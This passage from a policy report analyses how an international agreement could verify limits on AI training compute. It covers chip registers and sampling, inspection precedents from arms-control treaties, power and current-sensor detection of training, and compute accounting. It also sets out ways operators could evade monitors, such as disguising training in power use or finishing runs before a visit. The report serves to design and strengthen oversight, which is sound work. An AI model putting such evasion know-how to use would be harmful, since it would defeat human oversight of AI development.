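n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/D))

The table applies the formula to one site with 20,000 chips and to a country with a million.

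| Chips missing | Sample needed from 20,000 | Sample needed from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 3,000 |
| 200 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 16 | 3,400 | 171,000 |

The number of chips inspectors must check depends mainly on the proportion that are missing. To detect a loss of 1 per cent, they need about 300 checks whether a site has 20,000 chips or 100,000. But the MIRI threshold is a fixed number of chips, so the number of checks grows with the size of the stock. To detect a loss of 16 chips, inspectors would have to check about 17 per cent of all the chips in the country.

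If the 20,000 chips are in 2,500 servers of eight, inspectors would have to visit nearly four-fifths of the servers to check a random sample of 3,400 chips. The formula works only if inspectors recognise every missing chip in the sample. If an operator had left convincing dummies in the servers and inspectors spotted only half of those they checked, the sample would have to double.

Inspectors could instead take small samples repeatedly, since a later sample can detect a missing chip that earlier ones did not. If 16 chips are missing from the site, a sample of 300 has about a one-in-five chance of revealing the loss, and 13 such samples would raise the chance above 95 per cent. At one sample every 90 days, that would take about three years, but 16 H100s could reach the treaty's training ceiling in two years.

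This suggests that 16 is workable as a legal limit but too low as a target for sampling. The IAEA makes a similar distinction. Its stated objective is the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and a state can ask it to exempt small amounts from the usual checks. An AI agreement could keep the limit at 16 and design its sampling to detect the loss of 1,000 chips anywhere in a country, which would take about 3,000 checks for a stock of a million chips. But a party that removed 200 chips would then have a better than even chance of escaping detection in any one round, and 200 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two months.

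### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors draw their sample from the register, so even a perfect count cannot reveal a chip that was never on it. This worry is older than the IAEA. Mayhew and colleagues cite a warning in a 1946 American report that inspection added to otherwise uncontrolled national atomic programmes would "not be an adequate safeguard". Finding undeclared chips requires evidence from outside the declaration.

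Production records could provide an independent total. Inspectors could take the number of chips sold over the past few years, subtract those on registers and those destroyed, and ask where the rest went. Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro have sales records. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government programmes bought their chips through channels that left a trace. But they estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A range that wide shows how hard it is to reconstruct past sales. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips.

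Tracking from the factory would avoid this problem for new chips. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared cluster. Production would stop at any plant where they could not track the chips. The INF Treaty set a precedent by letting each side keep a permanent watch at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

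Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also favour locating chips at a starting point and then monitoring them. They think this would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips and partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Factory tracking would stop new chips from adding to a hidden stock, but it would not reveal chips already there. Scher and colleagues reject the argument that new production will soon make the old chips unimportant, because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total.

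Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature. A government could disguise one as an aluminium smelter, which uses a comparable amount of power, so the draft suggests that inspectors might visit all the smelters. But sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as sixteen American homes, so a satellite would be unlikely to spot them in a town.

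Whistleblowers could reveal sites of any size. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification down to 16 chips, arguing that even a carefully divided secret project involves many people. That is plausible for a hidden hall with thousands of chips, but much less convincing for three servers in a locked room, which a few trusted employees could run.

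The register would make such discoveries easier to interpret. If a chip found on the black market was on the register, somebody had removed it from a declared site. If it wasn't, somebody had probably left it out of the declaration or smuggled it into the country. Each government could also check the other side's first register against what its own intelligence services already knew, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want states to start looking for clusters before the treaty takes effect. If the register omitted a large site that those services had already found, the government would have reason to doubt the rest of the declaration.

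The next table gives the draft's estimates of how easily others could find a cluster, along with the time the cluster would need to reach the prohibited level of training. The times assume that the chips use a faster 8-bit number format and run at half their rated speed for that format.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easily others could find the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Hard to hide |
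| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably within reach of intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

Clusters of around 1,000 chips look the most worrying, because one of them could complete a prohibited run well within a single 90-day reporting period, and Scher and colleagues do not know whether anybody would find it. Smaller clusters are harder to find but much slower, although ten hidden sites with 100 chips each could match one site with 1,000 if the connections between them were good enough.

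This uncertainty should also influence how inspectors divide their time. As long as intelligence services cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, raising the national sample from 3,000 chips to 171,000 would add little confidence that a country was complying. The extra inspectors would probably be more useful checking chip factories and server makers' sales records.

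## What happens during a routine inspection

The opening inventory lists what should be at each site, and inspectors return regularly over the following years to check whether it is still there. The US-Russian missile treaties contain the most detailed public rules for such visits.

### A visit to a missile base

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One visits, to bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight Type Two, to sites with only non-deployed ones. START I had allowed 28 a year, of four types. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the lower number was enough because Russia had closed many of its sites. A Type One visit also combined two of the older inspections, one to check the declared data and one to count a missile's re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry its warheads.

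The United States and Russia settled travel arrangements well before any inspection under New START. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* gave each party five days after the treaty took effect to list the types of aircraft its inspectors would use, and gave the other party ten days to object. American teams bound for western Russia gathered at Darmstadt in Germany, and those bound for the east gathered at Yokota air base in Japan. They planned each trip using the latest data exchange, which listed the weapons they should expect at every base.

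The treaty required at least 32 hours' notice before the team landed at an agreed point of entry, such as Ulan-Ude in Siberia. The team named the base only after landing. The host then had to stop moving treaty items out of that base and take the inspectors there. The host therefore had time to arrange transport and escorts, but little chance to prepare the base being inspected.

Escorts from the host country stayed with the inspectors and handled the items being inspected. START I set detailed rules for each step of inspecting a container. According to the State Department's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*, inspectors first looked inside the container and measured what was there. They had to stop if that settled whether it held a missile of the declared type. Otherwise, an escort took the contents out and the inspectors looked again. The treaty also specified the measuring tools. An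 American team could bring five 30-metre tapes and ten 3-metre tapes, according to the State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*.

At the end of the inspection, the American and Russian team chiefs signed a factual report of what had happened at the site. The two governments judged compliance for themselves.

### Nuclear and chemical plants

Limits on inspections differ between agreements. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement caps the working time inspectors can spend at each plant, while New START capped the number of visits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, limits the length of each visit to a chemical plant. The time allowed depends on which of the convention's lists, or schedules, the plant's chemicals are on. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals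 are used commercially on a large scale.

| Type of visit | Notice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New START | 32 hours before landing | 18 visits a year |
| IAEA, nuclear reactor | Usually a week | 50 inspector-days a year |
| IAEA, plant processing plutonium | Usually 24 hours | Rises with the amount of material |
| OPCW, Schedule 2 plant | 48 hours | 96 hours on site |
| OPCW, Schedule 3 plant | 120 hours | 24 hours on site |

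The IAEA may also make some routine visits without notice, choosing them at random. It tells the state roughly when to expect announced and unannounced visits, but not the day. A plant manager therefore has to keep the records in order all the time, which is a main purpose of unannounced visits.

Inspections of chemical plants are probably the closest match for inspections of data centres, because most of the plants belong to private companies with trade secrets and no connection to weapons. When a visit ends, the inspectors have 24 hours to review their preliminary findings with the host, and both sides sign the written findings. The inspectors then have ten days to write a final report, to which the host can attach its comments. An operator that disagrees with a finding therefore gets its objection on the record before anyone acts on the finding.

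### Living at the factory gate

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors continuously monitored two missile plants for thirteen years. Thirty Americans lived beside the factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. According to Scher and colleagues, the inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, but they could not enter the factory.

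START I used the same method with more detailed rules. Under the State Department's *Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol*, if the escort declared that a vehicle's closed compartment contained no missiles, the monitors could check further before the vehicle left. If the escort declared that a covered object was a missile of a monitored type, he had to demonstrate this to the monitors' satisfaction.

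Scher and Thiergart think that joint monitoring of data centre entrances could be ready in less than two years, since the fences and cameras already exist. But a single AI chip fits in a backpack, whereas a missile needs a large truck, so guards at a data centre would have to search staff and their bags, even though most of them would not be carrying chips. These searches would also not detect a model sent out over a network.

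Some civilian industries already accept permanent inspectors from their own government. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless federal inspectors are present. These examples show that businesses can operate with government inspectors on site, but they are weaker evidence that businesses would accept foreign inspectors.

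### An ordinary visit to a data centre

No government has agreed to routine visits of this kind. According to VOA, the US-Chinese talks planned for the November 2026 summit concerned ways for the two countries to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing AI systems. The visit below is a hypothetical example based on the proposals and the older treaties, and its numbers are illustrative.

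Suppose a country has 60 declared facilities and the inspecting party may make 18 visits a year, the number allowed under New START. If inspectors chose 18 different sites at random each year, each site would have a 30 per cent chance of a visit in a given year, and about a third of the sites would go three years without a visit. Inspectors could visit the largest sites more often, but they should still choose some sites at random, because an operator who knew that small sites would not be inspected could cheat there.

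The team picks a site with 20,000 H100s and gives 32 hours' notice before landing. At full rated speed, the site could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling, in 14 hours. An operator in the middle of a banned run could therefore complete it, delete the files and put customers' work back on the chips before the inspectors arrived. Shorter notice would help only a little. The agreement would need to forbid removing chips or deleting logs once the team has named the site, and the logs would have to be hard to alter. Even then, inspectors could rarely expect to catch a run in progress. They would mostly check that the chips and instruments were still in place and that the records were consistent.

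On the first morning the operator gives the inspectors its current register, and they draw 300 chips from it at random. As the previous section showed, a sample of this size would probably reveal if 1 per cent of the chips were missing. The 300 chips would be spread over about 285 of the site's 2,500 servers. The operator's software can list the serial numbers in a few minutes, but the operator controls the software, so the inspectors also need to see the chips. This requires moving customers' work elsewhere and then switching off each server. If a pair of inspectors needed 15 minutes for each server, three pairs would take about three working days.

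Inspectors would also walk through the building with the plans, looking for servers that are not on the register. A tape measure would be useful, since a room that is shorter than the plan shows may have a false wall.

**Seals.** Numbered seals on the rack doors could save much of this work. If a seal is undamaged and its number matches the last report, nobody has opened the rack since the previous visit, and the inspectors can leave its servers running. But technicians have to break seals to make repairs. If one chip in a hundred failed each quarter, and each rack held four servers, technicians would open about a quarter of the racks between quarterly visits. The inspectors would then have fewer than 80 servers to examine, which three pairs could do in less than a day. After three years without a visit, technicians would have opened nearly all the racks, and the seals would save almost no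 time.

An annual quota like New START's looks too small for large data centres. Quarterly visits to all 60 facilities would mean 240 visits a year. If the agreement also required inspectors to watch the destruction of broken chips, as the MIRI draft does, they could do this during the same visits.

Inspectors read the site's power meters and check them for tampering. They then choose a few jobs from the operator's log and ask for supporting documents for each, such as the customer's order and the bill. Scher and Thiergart note that checks are harder at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds. A site with only one type of chip would therefore be easier to inspect, but few operators buy all their equipment at once.

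Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning part of a declared job on small clusters that both parties would physically secure. They list detecting code and data designed to fool such a partial rerun as an unsolved research problem. Until somebody solves it, a matching result would be good evidence against an honest mistake but weaker evidence against careful cheating.

**Interviews.** Two inspectors talk separately to a night-shift technician, a network engineer and a security guard. They ask each one ordinary questions, such as which halls were busy last month, who brought in new equipment and what broke. Baker and colleagues see inconsistencies between answers as one way to discover a violation, though the method depends on how well interviewees can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. An escort's presence would also affect what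 people say. The agreement could give interviewees the right to speak alone, and inspectors could choose interviewees at random so that being chosen does not mark someone as an informer.

**Small discrepancies.** Suppose 296 of the 300 chips are where they should be. Three are in the repair room with a signed work order, and the last has a serial number that doesn't match the register because someone swapped two digits when typing it. The inspectors check the chips and the paperwork and correct the register. They should still report all four cases. If a site usually has three or four such discrepancies in a sample of 300, a later team that finds thirty has reason to ask why. If the operator cannot explain a discrepancy before the team leaves, the report should give the serial number, the operator's account and a date for a fuller answer.

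On the last evening, the team leader and the host's representative sign the report, with any objections attached. It covers the sample, the seals that inspectors checked or replaced, the meter readings and the people they interviewed. As in the missile treaties, the inspectors would leave the judgement on compliance to others. A typical report would contain little of note and closely resemble the previous one.

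*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" and finds that the only obstacle to periodic visits is the amount of labour they require. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits, in which the top level is meant to detect active deception. That level adds destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring to short-notice visits, and Brundage and colleagues, who devised the scale, consider it not yet feasible. Visits like the one above could therefore begin soon and would catch careless record-keeping and simple theft, but a government that had prepared for the inspectors might well deceive them.

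### Approving a training run

The MIRI draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve monitored training runs in writing, a task with little precedent in the missile treaties. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors must confirm that the training code uses only methods on an approved list maintained by the treaty's technical body. That body can also approve a set of small modifications in advance, so the developer does not have to stop for a new signature each time.

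This rule practically requires inspectors to be stationed at the largest sites. Approval becomes necessary at 10^22 FLOP, and a run of that size would take less than nine minutes on the 20,000 H100s in the example. A busy site could start several such runs in a day. The technical body may exempt safe activities, such as work on medical technology, or presume approval for them, and it would probably have to do so often.

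Requiring two signatures directly assures each power that the other has not let a dangerous run proceed. It also gives each a veto over the other's developers and those of every other member. A French company training a model in France would need both an American and a Chinese signature. The draft sets no deadline for the decision, so an inspector could delay a competitor for weeks without giving a reason. A time limit and a duty to state objections in writing would make such delays visible without removing the veto.

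### What inspectors may not see

Under managed access, the inspected party may hide some things or restrict access to them, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the INF Treaty gave inspectors managed access to missile bases. New START let the host cover re-entry vehicles so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. In a data centre, the operator could turn off screens, cover customers' names on the racks and show a log with project names removed.

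Hiding sensitive details limits what inspectors can learn. New START inspectors could count the covered objects on a missile but could not study them. With project names removed, data-centre inspectors could see that a job used 4,000 chips for six days but could not easily tell whether it belonged to the same project as a job from the month before. This matters if the agreement limits the total FLOP for each model, because an operator could split one large run into several smaller ones. Replacing each name with a code that stays the same from visit to visit would let inspectors link jobs from the same project while still hiding the customer.

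The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to remove data or electronic storage devices from the training facility. The technical body's staff may look at all the training data, under supervision and with a record of who has seen what. These rules protect personal and commercial information, but inspectors must do their work on site in the time available. They cannot take a puzzling piece of code away to show a colleague. If a suspicion arises a year later, they may have little to re-examine except notes.

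The same article lets the technical body ask for copies of the model during and after training. For many developers, the finished model is a more valuable secret than anything an inspector could take away on a memory stick. Under the draft, the technical body is to have strong security, but it will also share information about declared runs with the United States and China. Developers in other countries would have good reason to ask exactly what that information includes.

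The host may fear that the inspectors' equipment contains a spying device, and the inspectors may fear that the host's equipment gives false readings. The tape measures used under START I were safe partly because they could do so little. For more complicated instruments, inspectors could bring several identical ones and let the host choose which to use and which to take apart. Baker and colleagues call for devices that both sides have vetted. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western authors, discuss how to develop verification tools that both countries trust. The two sides would need to test these tools together before the first visit, since a dispute over a meter on arrival could waste the whole trip.

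The draft would also give foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter more to national security, and use more automated checks there instead. States seem unlikely to agree to anything else. But a rival would worry most about these sites, and for now a determined state could probably circumvent the automated checks. For some years, inspectors would therefore probably know less about military data centres than about ordinary commercial ones.

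### Who sends the inspectors

The inspectors could come from a rival government or an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw their figures on past treaties from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, which classifies each verification mechanism by who carries it out: the parties themselves, a body the treaty created, or an existing organisation to which the parties delegated the work.

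Of the 99 mechanisms, 61 are in two-party treaties and 38 are in treaties with more parties. In two-party treaties, the parties themselves carried out 58 mechanisms (95 per cent), and institutional inspectors, who work for an international body, carried out the other three (4.9 per cent). In the larger treaties, institutional inspectors carried out 47.4 per cent, though this is only 18 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues, using the same data, divide that share into 26 per cent for bodies that the treaty created and 21 per cent for outside organisations.

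These figures count mechanisms, so a treaty with ten kinds of inspection counts ten times as much as a treaty with one. They show what treaties provided for, but not how often anyone used a mechanism or whether it detected a violation. The effect of the number of parties is also hard to separate from other differences, since many of the two-party treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which had the money and staff to inspect each other. The analyses come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and differ slightly on how many agreements contain the 99 mechanisms (33 in one, 31 in the other). The broad pattern is clear enough, but it cannot show that an international body would do better work in an AI agreement.

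Practical arguments probably matter more than the percentages. If 20 states all inspected one another, they would have to organise 380 inspecting relationships, counting each direction separately. A single secretariat avoids this. Its findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue. They found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as party inspectors. Chennery and colleagues add that institutional inspectors tended to get access to wider areas, while party inspectors could examine individual items in more depth.

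A large advantage of party inspectors is that their own government believes them. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored how demanding 31 agreements were, from 0 to 100, using features such as the depth of access and whether inspections happened automatically. START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and INF (53.7) scored highest, and all three relied on party inspectors. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which used IAEA inspectors, was fourth (48.8). The scores depend on weights the team chose, which users can change in its online tool. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to politics, because both superpowers wanted strict checks and each could insist on them.

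The MIRI draft combines the two models. A technical body coordinates the work for all members, and American and Chinese inspectors check the most sensitive activity themselves. That should satisfy the American and Chinese governments. Some other countries might stay out because they would be inspected by the two powers with the largest stake in AI but have no equivalent right to approve runs in America or China. Alternatively, a mixed team from the technical body could make the routine visits, and any member whose site is on the list could send observers to visits elsewhere.

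### Finding and keeping inspectors

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. The IAEA carries out 3,000 verification activities a year, a little more than two for each facility. Permanent posts at data centres would need far more people. Staffing one post day and night means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. One American and one Chinese post at each of 60 sites would need about 600 inspectors for a single country. Inspectors could cover only the hours when runs start, or only the largest sites, but then more of the monitoring would have to be done with instruments.

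Pay is a serious obstacle to recruiting some inspectors. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. No international body is likely to match that. But most of the visit described above is reading serial numbers, checking seals and comparing documents, which a well-trained data centre technician could do. The inspectorate would need highly paid specialists mainly to read training code and judge unusual workloads, and it could borrow some from universities or national AI institutes for a year or two at a time. Former employees of AI companies would know where to look, but operators would object to showing their systems to someone who might soon return to a competitor.

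The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this rule for a steady loss of expertise. AI changes faster than chemical weapons, in cycles that they put at six to 24 months, so an inspector who stayed for seven years without retraining would be several generations out of date. But inspectors who leave after seven years take with them their knowledge of how particular sites usually look and which managers regularly lose paperwork. Longer contracts with regular retraining would suit routine work better than a fixed limit, at least for the staff who do most of the visits.

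Boredom may be a bigger threat than either. At Votkinsk, the inspectors watched trucks for thirteen years. A data centre inspector might compare tens of thousands of serial numbers in a career and never find a stolen chip. People who expect a match tend to see one, and an operator who had made friends with the team over many uneventful visits could take advantage of that. Rotating inspectors between sites and having two people read each number independently would help.

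The inspectorate could also test its teams by planting errors. With the host government's agreement, it could put a few wrong serial numbers in a register, without telling the team or the operator's staff, and count how many the inspectors found. If teams missed one planted error in five, their clean reports would be less reliable than they appeared, and the inspectorate could check larger samples or retrain the inspectors.

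## Monitoring between visits

Inspectors would spend only a few days each quarter at a data centre and would depend on instruments left at the site the rest of the time. These instruments are meant to provide what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence from seals, cameras and records that nothing has changed since the last check.

### Seals and cameras at nuclear sites

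Suppose inspectors have measured the used reactor fuel in a storage cask and the operator has closed the lid. Opening the cask to measure again would be slow and hazardous, so the inspectors put a seal on it. If they find the seal undamaged on the next visit, they can still rely on the old measurement.

A seal must be hard to repair or copy without leaving a trace, so that inspectors can tell whether someone has opened the cask. It doesn't have to prevent opening, and anybody with pliers can cut the wire. The IAEA's traditional metal seal has random marks inside its cap, which the agency photographs before use. When an inspector removes the seal and brings it back, staff compare the marks with the photograph. A forged seal would have different marks inside, even if the number on the outside were correct.

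Seals are less useful where work has to go on, such as at a cooling pond where the operator regularly moves fuel, so the IAEA uses cameras there. They take pictures often enough that nobody could bring in a heavy transport cask, load it and leave between two pictures. The camera sits in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows damage if someone has opened it. A tamper-proof enclosure would keep people out altogether, but Baker and colleagues consider this much harder to build.

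Inspectors often use seals and cameras at the same place, because a seal can break by accident and a camera can lose power. The IAEA's standard agreement treats them as a complement to nuclear material accounting. They help inspectors confirm that an earlier count still holds, but they don't correct mistakes in that count.

Cameras at a data centre's doors and loading bays could back up the rack seals described earlier. When a technician breaks a seal to replace a server, the footage should show one server leaving and one arriving on the date in the work order. Baker and colleagues note that security cameras are already standard in data centres, although an operator's own cameras would not satisfy a rival government.

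Inspectors who lose track of chips can count them again, but they may find no evidence of a computation that nobody recorded. Continuity of knowledge is therefore harder to maintain for how chips are used than for where they are, and it needs other instruments.

### What the instruments would record

The table gives the main candidates. No international agreement yet uses any of them to monitor AI data centres.

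| Instrument | What it could establish | What it could not establish | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone moved or opened the equipment | What the chips computed | On sale |
| Power meter for a whole site | Whether the power use had the regular rhythm of training | How much processing the site did, or for which model | Meters on sale; detection method tested on simulated data |
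| Current sensor on each chip | Whether the chip's activity resembled recordings of declared work | Whether those recordings were honest | Laboratory prototype |
| Network tap between servers | Whether the data traffic fitted the declared work | What happened inside each server | Design; existing equipment may be suitable |
| Network tap between chips | The same, in much more detail | Whether the work was as declared, until analysis methods improve | Design |
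| Security features in the chips | Which code and data the chips used | Anything reliable, if somebody has broken the feature | Basic versions on sale; a complete log is a design |

**Power meters.** Training and inference use electricity differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange their results and start again. During training, a site's power use can drop from nearly full to 20–25 per cent and recover within seconds, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how such sites strain power networks. The load from inference varies more randomly.

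Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter outside the operator's control could detect the repeating cycle in power use that training produces. The cycle repeats about once a second, but its speed drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency fails. They instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the recordings without a large training run.

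The team also tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective one hid it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so in small-scale tests the developer needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

These results are encouraging for a cheap instrument, but all the power data was simulated. The team had to choose some of the simulation's values itself, including how strongly inference makes the power fluctuate. Other work with a regular cycle would also set off the detector. A site that is allowed to train small models would show the same power cycle as one training a forbidden model, so this meter would be most useful at sites that have declared only inference.

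**Current sensors.** Measuring each chip separately gives much more detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports 23.4 hours of readings from a current sensor clamped around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. For part of that time, the chip was doing what had been declared, which was reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle. The rest included training, both undisguised and disguised in five ways.

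Earlier researchers had used labelled examples to teach software to recognise AI training. Kimpson describes two studies with accuracies of 97 and 98 per cent, but in one, detection fell to 43 per cent against a disguise that was not among the software's examples. He therefore gave his own software only recordings of the declared work and had it flag anything different, so inspectors do not have to guess how an operator might cheat.

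The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, disguised or not. In a separate test on a continuous recording, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring thousands of chips would produce frequent false alarms.

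The method depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so inspectors would quickly notice that mistake. But if an operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the software could later miss hidden training without showing a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely, probably during a routine visit, and make new ones when the operator changed its declared work. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the models an agreement would cover. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for a large model spread over thousands of chips.

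**Network taps.** A network tap copies data as it passes between machines. It could show, for example, whether a group of servers is exchanging the large volumes of data typical of training. Baker and colleagues explain that the best place for a tap would be between individual chips, but the links there carry about a terabyte a second and use proprietary designs. Links between servers are easier to reach and roughly ten times slower, but a tap there would miss everything that happens inside a server.

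Even a tap on one of these slower links would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could store only random samples. If the operator encrypts the traffic, inspectors would also need access to the keys. Nobody has worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections, which avoids much of this analysis. Under their proposal, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger volumes of data needed to train one model efficiently across many groups. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, a group of 128 H100s would need about 230 days to reach 10^24 FLOP by itself. But it could reach the MIRI draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training in about 23 days, so inspectors would still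 need some evidence of what each group was doing. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, which would make a fixed limit on link speed less effective over time.

**Security features in chips.** Only the chip handles the code and data directly. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature. That software could then sign a record of each job and keep a running count, so that the operator could not delete a record unnoticed. Researchers have published open-source software that produces a limited version of these signed records.

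Inspectors would have to trust a chip that the operator controls and that a company in a rival country may have designed. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Manufacturers can fix some faults with software updates, but others last until the chip is replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

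**Installing and reading the instruments.** The 10,000-chip site in the next example would need 10,000 current sensors to monitor each chip separately, or about 313 if each sensor covered a rack of four eight-chip servers. Using one sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The operator would fear spying through these instruments too, so Baker and colleagues suggest simple, published designs. Inspectors could read the stored data on site under supervision, following IAEA practice, but with quarterly visits the data could be up to three months old. A connection to the inspectors' headquarters would be faster but would worry the operator more. As a compromise, the instrument could send a short daily message stating that it was working and whether its readings were within the agreed range. The message would have a fixed format, and the operator could read it before it left the building.

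### Compute accounting

None of these instruments directly measures the total number of FLOP, which is what most proposed limits refer to. For compute accounting, inspectors would have to estimate it before they could compare it with the declaration:

Processing done = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

The number of chips comes from the register, and seals and cameras help to confirm that it has not changed. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer, though inspectors who don't trust the manufacturer may want to test it. Power meters can show how long the chips were active. The share of peak speed achieved is less than 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

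Take a site with 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. They run for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at 40 per cent of peak:

10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The inspectors then add up the declared jobs. Suppose these account for 95 per cent of the total. The unexplained 5 per cent is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is five times the MIRI limit for post-training and half its limit for training. Errors in the estimate could explain the whole gap, but it is also large enough to include a forbidden round of post-training.

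Over the 90 days between updates of the register, the same 5 per cent would come to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the limit for a complete training run. Random errors would partly cancel out over a longer period, but the error from always slightly overestimating the chips' speed would not.

The problem grows with the size of the site. The next table uses the same speed and the same 30 days.

| H100s at the site | Total processing (FLOP) | Share equal to the training limit | Share equal to the post-training limit |
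|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

At a site with 1,000 chips, inspectors could leave a tenth of the processing unaccounted for and still be sure that no forbidden training run had taken place that month, but at a site with 100,000 chips they would have to account for about 99 per cent. Ordinary variation can be larger than the remaining 1 per cent. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, the speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which Kimpson and colleagues attribute to temperature.

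The share of peak performance achieved is usually the least certain number in the formula. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. Large training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent. In the example, an error of two percentage points, 38 instead of 40, would produce the whole 5 per cent gap.

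Baker and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with this uncertainty. In one, inspectors assume that the operator worked efficiently and check whether the declared jobs needed all the hours the chips ran. The 10,000 chips were active for 7.2 million chip-hours. At 45 per cent of peak, the declared jobs would have taken 11 per cent fewer hours than at 40 per cent. If inspectors assume 45 per cent, an honest operator whose less skilled engineers reached only 40 would have a gap it could not explain. If inspectors accept 40 per cent when the operator reached 45, the spare hours would be enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of other work. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators to become more efficient, perhaps with compensation, so that inspectors can use the stricter assumption.

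Inspectors could also estimate computation from electricity use, but the energy used for each operation varies with the type of calculation and even with the numbers being multiplied. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which uses measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chip, concludes that power readings alone limit undeclared work only weakly. In the paper, adding re-execution and other restrictions reduced the room for undeclared work to 5.9 per cent of the machine's capacity at best. If the same percentage applied to the 10,000 H100s, they could perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work a month.

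The remaining option is to count the hours in which each chip's activity matched a recording of declared work, as in Kimpson's experiment on the H200. This avoids converting electricity into FLOP. Inspectors would still have to check that the operator had not found a faster way to do the declared work while producing the same pattern of activity. Baker and colleagues leave this question open.

For a large site, compute accounting would therefore be good at ruling out a breach many times the limit, but not one just above it. Baker and colleagues accept this and think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of compute. The MIRI limits are so strict that a site with 100,000 chips probably could not show compliance through accounting alone.

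### Rerunning part of the declared work

Compute accounting also assumes that the declared jobs took place. An operator could declare work it never did, or exaggerate how much processing a job required, to explain hours spent on something else. Partial re-execution is meant to detect this by rerunning samples of the declared work on trusted machines.

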